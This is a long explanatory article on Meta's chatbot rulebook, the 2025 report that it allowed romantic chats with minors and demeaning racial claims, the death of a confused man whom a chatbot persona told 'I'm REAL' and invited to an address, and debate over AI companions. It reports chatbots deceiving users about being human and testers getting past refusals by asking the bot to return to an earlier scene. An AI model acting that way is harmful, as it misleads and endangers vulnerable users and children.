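# Meta's behavior rules for its AI chatbots and the 2025 report on its content risk standards

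## Meta's chatbots and who wrote their rules

Meta Platforms is the American company that owns Facebook, Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp. Since September 2023 it has offered chatbots on those apps. A user writes a message, and a large language model, a program that has learned the patterns of language from huge amounts of text, composes the reply. An internal rulebook of more than 200 pages, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", partly determines what Meta allows in these replies. In August 2025 the news agency Reuters reported, in a story Global News ran as *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, that the standards had allowed romantic conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, deleted the passages and called them errors, while critics read them as company policy.

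### The assistant and the characters

Meta AI is the company's general-purpose assistant for questions and tasks. An AI character is a chatbot with a name and personality that Meta or a user created. Both run on the same technology, but people use characters more for companionship or amusement than for answers.

Meta announced its AI assistant and a set of AI characters at Connect, its annual conference, in September 2023. Meta's *Introducing New AI Experiences Across Our Family of Apps and Devices* (2023) describes the assistant as a helper that can search the web, make images and join a group chat to suggest a hiking trail. Meta released 28 characters alongside it to users in the United States. Fourteen of them had a celebrity's likeness on launch day. Snoop Dogg played a "Dungeon Master", Tom Brady a sports debater called Bru, and Paris Hilton a detective called Amber.

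Most of Meta's rivals were then building one assistant for everything. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told the conference that he did not expect everyone to use a single superintelligence and that people would want a variety of AIs (Tech Brew, 2023). Like human users, Meta's characters had Facebook pages and Instagram accounts, and Platformer's *The synthetic social network is coming* noted that people would message them in the same inbox as their friends and family.

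Billie is the most important character in the later story. Meta gave it the face of Kendall Jenner, the model and reality-television star, listed it as a "No-BS, ride-or-die companion", and promoted it as a big sister who could give advice. Adults could probably tell that Jenner was not typing the messages, but an anecdote in Fortune (2023) suggests that some children could not. Elizabeth Adams, a child psychiatrist who runs an AI reading company, asked her nine-year-old daughter why Jenner's character was named Billie. It did not occur to the girl that Billie might be a machine, and she guessed that Jenner was hiding her identity because she was famous.

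### What Meta said about safeguards in 2023

In a safety post published with the launch, *Building Generative AI Features Responsibly* (2023), Meta said experts had spent thousands of hours "red teaming", or trying to provoke bad replies so that engineers could fix the cause. It said it had also trained its models on safety guidelines to reduce the chance of replies that were harmful or "inappropriate for all ages", and had built filters to catch harmful replies before they reached the user. Digiday reported that Zuckerberg spoke on stage of "building guardrails around inappropriate conversations".

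Meta's safety post warned of inaccurate and inappropriate outputs. Bloomberg's *Meta's Clegg Working to Prevent 'Inappropriate' Replies from New AI Chatbots* (2023) reported in October that the company "can't guarantee" its chatbots would avoid saying something unwelcome.

Teenagers could use the chatbots from the start. In a letter to Zuckerberg, the Democratic senator Ed Markey urged Meta to pause the release until it understood the effect on young users (Markey, 2023). A month later, Meta's vice president for North America policy replied that the features were open to people aged 13 and up, that staff routinely tested and retrained the models to keep them suitable for that whole age range, and that parents who used its supervision tools would get a notice when their teenager first chatted with an AI (Meta, 2023). Markey had also asked whether Meta had researched the social and emotional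 effects of chatbots on young people. The reply listed parental tools, a guide for teenagers and two advisory councils, but cited no study. Neither the letter nor the safety post mentions romantic role-play.

### From 28 characters to thousands

Meta withdrew the celebrity characters in the summer of 2024, after less than a year. Some people who tried them found them odd, according to TechRadar's *Meta’s celebrity AI avatars go from celeb status to no-shows*. A spokesperson said at the time that Meta had learned from them how people use AIs "to connect and create", according to BusinessGhana's *Meta scraps celebrity AI chatbots after less than a year*. Meta replaced them with AI Studio, which lets users make their own characters.

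Meta opened AI Studio in the United States on 29 July 2024 (Meta, 2024). Users could start from a template or from scratch, then set a character's name, personality, tone, picture and tagline. They could keep the character private, share it with friends and followers, or open it to anyone on Instagram, Messenger, WhatsApp and the web. Instagram creators could also set up an AI version of themselves to answer fans' messages, with a label on its replies. On 10 August 2026 Meta announced that people could no longer create or edit characters, though existing ones would stay active.

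AI Studio made Meta's rules more important. For the 2023 cast, Digiday reported, Meta had employed writers and producers and brought in user researchers and its diversity, civil rights and technical teams. A company can supervise 28 personalities that way but not thousands invented by strangers, even with some screening, so the limits on the underlying model become the main way to keep a character within bounds.

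Horwitz (2025), in *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York*, reported that after the change Meta kept one of its own characters, a variant of Billie, on Messenger under the name "Big sis Billie". A stylised picture of another dark-haired woman replaced Jenner's face, but the opening message, an offer of help from "your older sister and confidante", stayed exactly the same. The chatbot invited Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old from New Jersey, to visit, and he was setting out on that trip in March 2025 when he had a fatal fall. By then users had created most of the characters on Meta's apps, but Meta had created Big sis Billie itself and so could not attribute the chatbot's personality to a user.

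Other AI accounts left over from 2023 caused a smaller controversy in January 2025. A Meta vice president had told the *Financial Times* that the company expected AI characters to exist on its platforms much as human accounts do, with their own profile pictures and posts. *Meta scrambles to delete its own AI accounts after backlash intensifies* (Morrow, 2025) describes how people then searched for such accounts and shared the clumsy pictures and false statements they found. The best known account was "Liv", whose profile described a "proud Black queer momma". Users complained that they could not block the accounts, and Axios' *Meta deletes 2023 AI-generated profiles after uproar* (2025) counted Liv and 27 other personas among the removals. Meta had already shut down most of the profiles by the summer of 2024, according to Ammon News' *Meta is killing off its own AI-powered Instagram and Facebook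 profiles*. 404 Media's *Meta's AI Profiles Are Indistinguishable From Terrible Spam That Took Over Facebook* called them old and "a colossal failure".

### How a written standard changes a chatbot's replies

The Content Risk Standards define what Meta's staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when they build and train the chatbots. Users never see the document, but it influences the chatbots through the people who judge sample replies. Meta described this method in *Building Generative AI Responsibly* at the 2023 launch.

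The model first produces replies to a range of prompts, and people label each reply safe or unsafe under company policy. Those labels are used to train a second program, a "reward model", to score new replies roughly as the human judges would. Engineers then adjust the chatbot to produce more replies that score well. Meta built a separate reward model for helpfulness because a reply can do exactly what the user asked and still be unsafe, and a single score handled that conflict badly. Finally, filters check prompts and replies, and if they flag either one, the user gets a pre-written safe answer instead.

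Changing the wording of the rules can therefore change how the chatbot behaves without any change to its code. Suppose a user leads a character into a love scene and the model drafts something explicit. If the rules forbid explicit content, the reviewer marks the draft unacceptable, and training makes such replies less likely. The Wall Street Journal's *Meta’s ‘Digital Companions’ Will Talk Sex With Users* (2025) reported that Meta made a carve-out, a stated exception to the general rule, for romantic role-play. Under that exception, the reviewer should pass the same draft. If Meta still trained its models in 2025 as it had in 2023, passing the draft would not only remove a penalty but also make similar replies more likely, because the safety reward model gives higher scores to replies that resemble those people have passed.

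According to the document, "acceptable" outputs are not necessarily "ideal or even preferable". The standards set the limit of what a reviewer may approve, and a model may seldom produce anything close to that limit. But a reviewer who follows the rules has no grounds to reject an output within it.

Contractors do part of this reviewing and see real conversations. Smith (2025) described four contractors who came across users' names, phone numbers and email addresses in the chats. Meta had hired them through Alignerr and Outlier, two firms that supply human reviewers for AI training. Parents got much more general information. ConnectSafely's *Parent's guide to generative AI* (2025), which Meta hosts on its site, mentions "content standards that tell a generative AI model what it can and cannot produce" but does not say what those standards are.

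### The offices that had a say

Reuters reported that, according to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including the chief ethicist, approved the standards. This is the firmest evidence of who was responsible for the rules, but it is thin because it shows who approved them, not who drafted them. Reuters did not date the approval, name the ethicist, or report which department had proposed the passages on children or whether anyone had objected to them. It is also unclear how closely the approvers read the document. A lawyer might sign off on 200 pages after checking the parts that carry legal risk. The list does rule out one version of the "error" account, in which a junior employee or a contractor wrote the rules and nobody senior was responsible for them.

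Of these departments, public policy is the one whose position is hardest to determine. Nick Clegg, Meta's head of global policy until early 2025, wrote in an email that he thought the company's approach to sexualized AI companions (chatbots that people use for friendship, emotional support or romance) was unwise. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) quotes the email, which became public through a lawsuit that New Mexico's attorney general filed against Meta in 2023. Yet public policy staff approved the standards. They may have done so after Clegg left, without asking him, or despite his doubts, but there is no way to tell without a date for the approval.

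The list does not include the staff responsible for child safety and platform integrity as a group. Some may have counted as public policy, since one of them, Ravi Sinha, was head of child safety policy. In January 2024 Sinha objected in writing to romantic characters that posed as minors, and Antigone Davis, Meta's global safety head, agreed. Their messages show that safety staff could warn and lobby, but not that they could stop a product.

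In November 2023, about two months after the characters appeared, Meta dissolved its Responsible AI division, whose main job was to prevent harm from the company's AI. Verdict reported that most of the members moved to the generative AI team and the rest to AI infrastructure. A Meta representative said in IBTimes UK's *Meta Splits Up Its Responsible AI Team* that they would keep supporting responsible development across the company. They may have done so, but most of them now worked inside the group that was building the chatbots. Reuters' account of the standards does not connect the division with the standards.

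That group answered to the executives whom employees called "GenAI leadership", who decided what to build and how fast. In March 2024 an employee wrote that colleagues had "pushed hard for parental controls" but that generative AI leadership had refused, "stating Mark decision". The Wall Street Journal reported a year later that product leaders were comfortable with the balance they had struck between usage and propriety. Their role in shaping the text of the standards is less certain. Engineering staff approved it, and some of them presumably worked under these executives, but no source links an individual product leader to a specific passage. Responsibility became even less clear in May 2025, when a reorganization gave the assistant and AI Studio to one team and the underlying Llama models to another. Axios' *Meta shuffles AI team to compete with OpenAI and Google* (2025) describes the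 teams' duties but assigns the behavior rules to neither.

Zuckerberg's name is not on the list of approvers either, but he reportedly exerted influence earlier. Two people familiar with the meetings told Horwitz that in 2024 he scolded product managers for rolling out digital companions too cautiously and complained that safety restrictions had made the chatbots boring. The Wall Street Journal traced the exception for romantic role-play to a similar rebuke. It also reported that late in 2024 he agreed to bar registered teenage accounts from user-made characters. A Meta spokesman denied that Zuckerberg had resisted safeguards. All of these accounts come from other people's recollections and notes. The documents that New Mexico cited in its January 2026 filing include no message or memo that Zuckerberg wrote.

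## What the standards allowed, and whether it was a mistake

The Reuters story of 14 August 2025, which Global News carried in full, quoted only a small part of the Content Risk Standards. Most of the quoted entries pair an output that reviewers should accept with one they should reject. The two usually differ in how explicit or extreme they are.

### Children

The rule that caused the outcry allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", with two limits. A chatbot could not describe a child under 13 in terms that made the child sound sexually desirable, and it could not "describe sexual actions to a child when roleplaying" (Jackson, 2025, *Meta AI Allowed ‘Romantic or Sensual’ Chats With Children*). The standards otherwise allowed a chatbot to praise a child's attractiveness, and in one approved example it admired the body of an eight-year-old.

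The first limit covered only children under 13, the age at which Meta let people start using the chatbots. For the teenagers allowed to use them, the only limit in the quoted text was the one on sexual acts. Engadget's *An internal Meta AI document said chatbots could have 'sensual' conversations* printed two sample replies to a high-school student that illustrate this limit. The acceptable reply was a physical love scene, and the unacceptable one said outright that sex would follow. A reviewer who learned from those samples would reject open references to sex and approve nearly everything milder.

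### Race, false stories and medicine

The standards banned hate speech but made an exception for statements that "demean people on the basis of their protected characteristics", such as race. Meta AI could therefore write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people. It could not call them animals, because the standards treated dehumanizing people as worse than demeaning them. Engadget quoted an acceptable answer from the standards, which stated as fact that Black people are less intelligent, cited average IQ scores in support, and included no disclaimer.

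The standards allowed false content if the output explicitly acknowledged that it was untrue. One of their examples was an article by Meta AI alleging that a living British royal has chlamydia, a sexually transmitted infection, which the standards classed as a "verifiably false" claim. The other rules that Reuters described give a reviewer no reason to reject this article, since it does not encourage a crime, give the reader medical advice or attack people for their race. Under the standards, then, a reviewer should reject the article if it has no disclaimer and pass it if a line is added saying that the claim is false.

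Requiring a disclaimer makes sense if a false story's only harm is deceiving its reader, but it does little to protect the royal. The user can copy the article, cut the disclaimer at the end and post the rest of what Meta AI wrote.

The rule on medical accuracy was looser still. If someone asked about advanced colon cancer, a chatbot could answer that the usual treatment was to prod the belly with "healing quartz crystals". This was allowed, according to the explanation Horwitz quoted, because "there is no policy requirement for information to be accurate". Yet the standards also barred Meta AI from giving definitive medical, legal or financial advice in phrases such as "I recommend", even when the advice was accurate.

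A more charitable reading is that the standards dealt with risky content and another team at Meta may have been responsible for accuracy, so the crystals example only meant that reviewers were not supposed to grade mistakes. The wording counts against this reading because it refers to the lack of any policy requirement, not to a requirement kept elsewhere. Meta's chats did begin with a warning that information might be inaccurate.

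### Pictures, and the difference between hosting and producing

A disclaimer did not make sexual images of public figures acceptable. The standards told reviewers to refuse a request for an image of Taylor Swift naked and another that exaggerated her figure. For a third request, which showed her topless and covering herself with her hands, the standards suggested deflecting the user by returning a picture of Swift holding an enormous fish.

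The rules on violence let Meta AI create violent images but barred the most extreme ones. In response to "kids fighting", it could show a boy punching a girl in the face, but not a realistic image of one small girl impaling another. If a user asked for a man disemboweling a woman, it could show him threatening her with a chainsaw but not using it on her. It could also show someone punching or kicking an elderly person, as long as the image contained no death or gore.

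These rules look a lot like a social network's rules for its users' posts, which set how bad a post has to be before the company takes it down. In Reuters' *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids* (2025), Evelyn Douek, an assistant professor at Stanford Law School who studies how technology companies regulate speech, pointed out that letting a user post troubling material is different from producing it. She was puzzled that Meta would allow its chatbots to generate some of this content, including the passage on race. She said the law has no answers yet, but "morally, ethically and technically, it's clearly a different question".

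A social network that leaves an offensive post up can say it is respecting the user's freedom to speak. That defense is weaker when the company's own model writes the text. Meta could reply that the user asked for the text and that the model is only a writing tool. This reply is reasonable for an essay written on request, but much less convincing when a chatbot character starts flirting with someone who never asked it to.

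### Meta's account

Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, told Reuters that the company should never have allowed such conversations with children. He said the examples and notes "were and are erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and that Meta had removed them. According to Stone, the company's policies prohibit content that sexualizes children, as well as sexualized role-play between adults and minors. He acknowledged that Meta had inconsistently enforced its ban on such conversations.

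Engadget and other outlets received a longer version of the statement, which explained how the error could have happened. Meta said that, separate from the policies, there were "hundreds of examples, notes, and annotations that reflect teams grappling with different hypothetical scenarios". A spokesperson told Fox News that the document was real but "does not accurately reflect our policies" (Miller, 2025, *Hawley opens probe into Meta after reports of AI romantic exchanges*). According to Semafor's *Senators press Meta on AI chatbots*, Meta explained that someone had added erroneous notes to the underlying policy document.

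This could well be true of some passages. A team that works through hundreds of awkward cases will get some wrong, and the people who approved the standards may have missed the mistakes. Internal messages from 2024 also show that people at Meta meant to have limits. Aaj News' *Zuckerberg blocked AI chatbot sex limits for minors, court says* (2026) describes a message in which an employee relayed Zuckerberg's view that chatbots should not have explicit conversations with at least the younger teenagers.

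But the policies Stone cited do not clearly forbid what the main rule allowed. They rule out the example of the eight-year-old, which plainly sexualized a child. Someone at Meta could still have believed that a chatbot's romantic chat with a 15-year-old, if it stopped short of sex, neither sexualized the teenager nor counted as role-play between an adult and a minor. The main rule is also hard to describe as a note on a hypothetical scenario, because it is a general permission with no scenario in it.

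Meta did not attribute the rest of the document to error. Stone said the company had not revised the other passages Reuters had flagged, and Meta had no comment on the race, royal, Swift or violence examples. Techyes' *Meta ai rules chatbots romantic minors* reports that Stone also did not explain who had added the notes on children or how long they had been there.

The document's caveat that acceptable outputs were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable" helps Meta only a little. It means that Meta could have permitted these replies without wanting them, but Meta claimed that its policy did not permit them.

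### The critics' account

Critics start from the fact that Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff approved the standards. In a letter to Zuckerberg, Markey (2025) called it "inexplicable" that the passage had ever been in a document they had approved. Markey also pointed out that the standards repeatedly used children in their examples, although Meta says it keeps children off its platforms. That is weak evidence by itself, because children lie about their age and a careful rulebook has to cover what reviewers should do when a user claims to be eight.

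The content of the entries about those children is stronger evidence that the rules were deliberate. Somebody chose 13 as the age for one limit, separated attractiveness from sexual desirability, and wrote samples for both sides of the line. That much structure does not come from an accidental error. One misguided team could still have written the entries, which is roughly what Meta says happened, but that team would have been making rules on purpose.

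Critics also had evidence from the chatbots themselves. The Wall Street Journal had begun testing them in January 2025, after hearing from people familiar with staff concerns, and held hundreds of conversations over several months. Some test accounts were registered on Instagram with an age of 13, and some testers began by giving an age and school grade. Meta AI and user-made characters both took part in sexual scenarios with supposed minors, and Meta AI did so even in voices licensed from celebrities such as the wrestler and actor John Cena. Meta AI often refused at first or changed the subject, but testers could regularly get around this by asking it to go back to the previous scene.

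Meta called the testing manipulative and unrepresentative of how most people use AI companions. A spokesman said the use described was "so manufactured" that it was "hypothetical" rather than just fringe. Nusca (2025) noted in *Meta changes AI chatbots after report* that the company did not deny that the chatbots had behaved this way.

Meta has a point about frequency, since reporters who look for failures cannot show how common those failures are. But the tests required no technical tricks, and a curious 14-year-old might easily ask a chatbot to return to an earlier scene. A Meta employee had already warned in an internal note that the AI would break its rules "within a few prompts" even if the user claimed to be 13.

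The tests don't match the standards as closely as critics suggest. The worst conversations went well past the ban on describing sexual actions to a child, so they show that Meta enforced its rules badly, not that the rules allowed everything the chatbots did. Damon McCoy, a professor who was an expert witness for New Mexico in its lawsuit, cited Meta's internal tests, in which the chatbots violated content policies up to 67% of the time, according to NYU Tandon's *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots*. Because a chatbot can only violate a rule that exists, the figure gives some support to Meta's claim that it had stricter policies, but it also suggests that those policies often had little effect.

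Meta's response to the tests is better evidence for the critics. After the Journal shared its findings, the company made a separate version of Meta AI for accounts registered to teenagers, which would not go beyond kissing. Even after learning what its chatbots were doing with minors, Meta still allowed a romantic scene with a 13-year-old. That limit is close to the one in the Content Risk Standards. According to Aaj News, a Meta employee had written in March 2024 that staff were working on "Romance AI chatbots" that under-18s would be allowed to use.

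Meta deleted the passages in August 2025, after Reuters asked about them. That would be consistent with an honest mistake if nobody senior had known about them until then. But the Journal had published its findings in April, and senators told Zuckerberg in a letter of 29 April that the chatbots' behavior was "not merely an innocent oversight" (U.S. Senate, 2025). State attorneys general wrote about the same findings in a letter of 27 May (South Carolina Attorney General, 2025). If Meta believed it had banned romantic talk with minors, it had good reason that spring to check its reviewers' rulebook, so either nobody there checked or somebody did and left the passages in.

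Allowing romantic chats with teenagers therefore looks more like a decision than an accident. Meta's explanation is more believable for the example about the eight-year-old. That example contradicts the policy Stone described, and nothing in the reported staff messages suggests that anyone wanted chatbots to talk to small children that way.

### What would settle it

The best evidence would be the document's revision history. Senator Hawley, the Republican who opened an investigation the day after the Reuters story, sent a letter demanding every draft, redline and final version of the standards, along with the policies that came before and after them (Hawley, 2025). If someone added the passages on children after the departments had signed off, Meta's account would be much stronger. If the passages were in the approved version, and especially if a lawyer or policy officer had commented on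 them, it would be hard to keep calling them stray notes.

Meta could also release the policies that the notes supposedly contradicted, with their dates. If a written ban on romantic talk with minors predated the notes and the same reviewers had it, that would be good evidence that the notes were a mistake. A general statement against sexualizing children would not be good evidence, because whoever wrote the standards may have thought they were applying it. Markey asked how examples get into the document and who approves them.

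Hawley's demand covered the guidelines for evaluators. Those guidelines and a sample of graded conversations would show whether contractors approved or rejected romantic replies to children. If contractors consistently rejected such replies, the notes did little damage, however they got into the standards.

Meta declined to give Reuters the updated document. In *15th August 2025*, Willison (2025) found the secrecy understandable but frustrating, because rulebooks like this are some of the best documentation of how AI systems "can be expected to behave".

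### The adult rules and the death of Thongbue Wongbandue

The dispute over whether the rules were a mistake does not extend to those for adults. Meta kept the provisions that allowed romantic role-play with adults and let chatbots give false information. According to Horwitz, the document also did not restrict chatbots from telling users that they were real people or proposing to meet them. Big sis Billie did both in its conversations with Wongbandue, the 76-year-old from New Jersey.

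Wongbandue had suffered a stroke in 2017 and had recently begun having bouts of confusion. His family gave Reuters the full transcript of his Facebook Messenger chats with the chatbot, about a thousand words long. His first message was the single letter "T", apparently a typing error. Early on he addressed the chatbot as his sister and invited it to visit, and the chatbot asked whether he was hinting at something more than a sisterly visit. Horwitz found no point at which Wongbandue expressed a wish for romantic role-play. The chatbot later said it had feelings for him beyond sisterly love, and he suggested they meet first.

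The chatbot, Big sis Billie, offered to come to New Jersey that weekend. Wongbandue proposed going to her instead and repeatedly asked whether she was real. The chatbot answered, "I'm REAL". When he asked where she lived, it gave him a street address in New York, an apartment number and a door code.

Meta warned at the top of the chat that AI generated the messages and that some might be inaccurate or inappropriate, but the chatbot's first few texts pushed the warning off the screen. "AI" appeared in small type under the character's name, while a blue check mark, which Meta uses to signal that a profile is authentic, appeared beside her picture. As with the invented article about the royal, Meta was relying on a label to correct a falsehood, this time for a confused man who had asked directly and received a false answer.

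The transcript shows why he wanted to go to New York, but not why he fell. His wife hid his phone and his son called the police to try to keep him at home, but on the evening of 25 March 2025 he set off for the train in the dark with a roller bag. He fell near a parking lot at Rutgers University, about two miles away, and had stopped breathing by the time an ambulance arrived. He died on 28 March after three days on life support. The death certificate gives the cause as "blunt force injuries of the neck".

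He would probably not have been on that road without the invitation. But his age, health and hurry, and the darkness, may all have contributed to the fall, and the transcript cannot show how much each mattered. His daughter Julie made a narrower complaint. She asked why the chatbot had to lie, though she did not object to it telling her father what he wanted to hear. She thought he would probably have stayed at home if it had not claimed to be real.

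A rule against chatbots claiming to be real would have given reviewers a reason to reject the most important message in the transcript. It might not have stopped the chatbot, since Meta's chatbots often broke the rules they did have. Meta declined to comment on the death or explain why it let chatbots call themselves real. It said only that the character was not Kendall Jenner and did not claim to be her. Four months after Wongbandue died, a Reuters reporter tried several of Meta's characters and found that they still flirted, often suggested meeting in person and assured the reporter that they were real. Big sis Billie proposed a date at an actual rooftop bar near Penn Station in Manhattan.

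## Zuckerberg's case for AI companions and the objections to it

Meta did not answer when Reuters asked why its chatbots start romantic conversations. But Zuckerberg had already defended AI companions in general terms in two long interviews in April 2025. In *Mark Zuckerberg*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him how to keep people's relationships with AI healthy. Stratechery's *An Interview with Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg About AI* discusses much of the same material.

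### The public argument

Zuckerberg told Patel that the average American has fewer than three friends and wants something like 15, so people feel alone more often than they would like. He thought chatbots would "probably not" replace in-person friendships, which he said were better in many ways when people could have them. But many people can't have enough of them. For them, the alternative to a chatbot may be an evening alone, and a chatbot could be better than that without being as good as a friend.

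He also pointed out that people were already asking Meta AI to help them prepare for a hard conversation with a girlfriend or a boss. He told Stratechery that everyone should probably have a therapist, that people without one would have an AI instead, and that this would add to their friendships. He wanted AI to help people "be a better friend" too, by remembering what was going on in their friends' lives and helping them make plans before the last minute. If this worked, people would spend more time with each other.

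Zuckerberg also argued that users should judge whether a companion is good for them. He said that "people are smart" and know what is valuable in their lives. He told Patel that when a company thinks a use of its product is bad but the user finds it valuable, the user is usually right and the company has not yet understood why. He told Stratechery that the user is right nine times out of ten, and that around 2017 he had made mistakes by deferring to "so-called experts" about what was good for Facebook's users. He expected the stigma around AI companions to fade as society found the words to explain why using them was rational.

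Zuckerberg conceded that bad things occasionally happen in a product and said the company should design it to minimize them. He also said that watching how people behave is the only way to answer many questions about these relationships. But he warned that ruling things out in advance "often cuts off value".

A shortage of friends is a reason to build AI companions, but the reason to put few limits on them is Zuckerberg's claim about users' judgment. That claim is weakest for the people in the Reuters stories. A 13-year-old is not usually the best judge of a romance with a chatbot. Wongbandue tried to find out what he was dealing with and got a false answer, so he could not weigh what the relationship was worth to him. In *Mark Zuckerberg Thinks You Don't Have Enough Friends*, 404 Media complained that Zuckerberg seemed unaware of the "deceptive and harmful" companions on his own platform.

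### The friendship figures

Zuckerberg named no source for either number. The technology blog Pixel Envy tried to trace both in *Meta's A.I. Television* and matched the first to a 2021 survey by the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, in which 49% of Americans reported having three or fewer close friends. Quartz guessed that he meant a 2023 Pew Research Center study, in which 40% of adults had three or fewer friends, including 8% with none, and 38% had five or more.

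According to the Pew figures, the typical adult has about four friends. Zuckerberg may have turned "three or fewer" into "fewer than three", a small slip but a noticeable one in a claim about the average person. His figure of 15 for the number of friends people want is less certain. He hedged it heavily when speaking to Patel, and told Stratechery only that the average American would like more than three.

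Zuckerberg's argument doesn't depend on the exact numbers, since many people who have several friends would still like more, but the numbers do affect how big the problem looks. If the average person has a dozen fewer friends than they want, nearly everyone could use a companion. The Pew figures suggest that the need is most serious among the much smaller group who have no friends, and those people may also be the most likely to depend heavily on a chatbot.

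### Alison Lee's objection

Alison Lee was a researcher in Meta's Responsible AI division until shortly before the company dissolved it. She now directs research and design at the Rithm Project, a nonprofit that has published guidelines for chatbots that children use. She agrees with Zuckerberg on one point, telling Horwitz that there is nothing inherently bad about children or adults going to a chatbot for advice without judgment or to rant about their day.

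Lee objects to how companies keep people coming back. Social media companies have long made more advertising money when people use their apps more. In her view, the best way to sustain that use is "to prey on our deepest desires to be seen" and affirmed, and this incentive has led the industry to blur the line between a human relationship and engagement with a bot. She thought Meta had made this worse by putting chatbots among users' direct messages, where people are used to talking to other people.

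If Lee is right, a company can't judge whether its chatbot helps people by how much they use it. Zuckerberg told Patel that people use things that are valuable to them, but a chatbot that flatters a lonely person will get more use whether or not that person's life improves. Patel raised a milder version of this worry. He described his own view as pretty libertarian but doubted that TikTok users would say they were happy with how much time they spent there. Zuckerberg answered that people have a good sense of what they want.

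Zuckerberg has a better reply. Earlier in the interview, he told Patel that Meta looks at the value people report as well as at what they do. Asking people is better than measuring how long they use a chatbot, but it only works if they know what they are talking to. Wongbandue, for example, would probably have said that he valued Big sis Billie.

Some evidence suggests that the incentive mattered at Meta. Current and former employees who had worked on the chatbots' design and training told Horwitz that the company's rules reflected its emphasis on boosting engagement. Zuckerberg told Stratechery that Meta's opportunities in AI included better advertising, more engagement with its feeds, and an assistant that would eventually recommend products and sell subscriptions. This does not prove that Meta made its companions flirtatious to raise revenue, since companies also make money from products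 that people are glad to have.

The Rithm Project's guidelines leave room for companions but caution against chatbots that pretend to be real people, claim a special connection with the user or initiate sexualized interactions. A chatbot could follow these guidelines and still help someone rehearse a difficult conversation. Wongbandue's widow, Linda, similarly said it would be fine for AI to guide someone her age out of a slump, but she asked what right Meta had to put "this romantic thing" in social media. Zuckerberg's argument from loneliness does not address her objection, because a lonely person's need for company does not justify a chatbot starting to flirt with them.

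### What research shows about loneliness

Justin McLeod, chief executive of the dating app Hinge, objects to AI friends more broadly. Fortune (2025) reported that he thinks they undermine real human connection and compared them to fatty food. His business is introducing people to each other, so he has a commercial interest in the answer, but researchers can test his claim.

The best known test is a four-week randomized experiment by researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu, Danry and colleagues, 2025). The researchers had 981 adults use ChatGPT daily and randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Participants who used the chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it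 and less social with other people. The voice versions seemed at first to do better than text on loneliness and dependence, but the advantage shrank at high levels of use.

The link with heavy use goes against Zuckerberg's prediction that AI will add to people's social lives, but it is only a correlation. The researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot and the topic, but participants chose how long to talk, and lonely people may have talked more. The experiment also had no group that went without a chatbot. The comparison between topics was randomized, however, and people told to discuss personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those with open-ended conversations, though they also tended to be less dependent. This result fits poorly with Zuckerberg's expectation that an AI will serve as a therapist for people who don't have one.

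Other experiments support Zuckerberg's view over shorter periods. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas et al., 2025) found that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. In a separate week-long experiment, the companion continued to reduce loneliness. These results are good evidence that a chatbot can relieve loneliness in the short term, but they don't show whether someone will have more or fewer friends after a year of using one, which was the subject of the "probably not" prediction.

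Neither study tested Meta's characters, and both had adult participants. They do not settle Zuckerberg's claim about replacement and have little bearing on whether a company should let chatbots have romances with teenagers.

### From AI friends to a personal agent

Zuckerberg's later public writing focuses less on AI as a friend and more on AI that helps people with their existing friendships. In *Personal Superintelligence*, a Meta letter dated 30 July 2025, he imagined an AI that would help its user "be a better friend to those you care about", and he did not mention companions. *The Future is for Everyone*, a Meta essay dated 10 August 2026, promises everyone an agent that works around the clock to improve their relationships, health, career and finances.

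Meta launched an agent of this kind, called Muse, in September 2026. ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026) reported that it is for people aged 18 and over. By late October, more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). Muse has its own computer in the cloud and keeps working on a user's goals between conversations.

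In a September interview with the journalist Alex Heath, translated into Chinese in 虎嗅网's *扎克伯格谈Muse* (2026), Zuckerberg said he wanted Muse to help him be a better father, husband and friend. His three-year-old daughter likes baking and he knows nothing about it. Each weekend Muse plans a project the two of them can manage and orders the ingredients, and he tells it afterwards which steps were too hard. (Cake pops turned out to be a poor choice for beginners.)

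Sherry Turkle, who founded MIT's Initiative on Technology and Self, found this kind of family life "dystopian". She asked what the AI was doing that a loving father couldn't or wouldn't want to do (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Zuckerberg’s vision for an AI assistant is far more intimate than ChatGPT*). The baking example offers a fairly good answer, because Muse plans and shops while Zuckerberg still bakes with his daughter. Turkle's worry is more persuasive when the agent takes part in the time together, as when Zuckerberg's essay describes his agent offering suggestions while they bake.

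Muse also changes the incentive that Lee criticized. Zuckerberg plans to take a very small cut of the transactions Muse handles and to sell subscriptions to heavy users, according to Heath's notes on the interview, published by Sources as *Mark Zuckerberg on Muse, Meta's biggest AI bet yet*. A company paid that way has less reason to prolong a conversation and more reason to encourage a purchase. Bell (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse*, reported that Zuckerberg expects the agent to earn more per user than Meta's apps.

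The distinction between an agent and a companion may not last. Users can change Muse's avatar, voice and basic character, and Zuckerberg said in another September interview that he had never thought there was one right personality for an AI, according to 龙, in *扎克伯格谈Muse*. He told Heath that an early tester who had been skeptical of technology was, within days, mainly concerned about whether she could keep the Muse that already knew her when the product launched. Stern (2026), in *Exclusive Mark Zuckerberg interview*, had the impression that he wanted a "much more intimate relationship" between Meta and its users.

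The August 2026 essay also bases a principle for AI behavior on Zuckerberg's trust in users. He wrote that an agent should share its user's goals and values, not the company's, within "important legal and safety boundaries". Those boundaries are hard to set. Two years earlier, Meta's staff had argued about where to put them for romantic chatbots.

### What he reportedly decided in 2024

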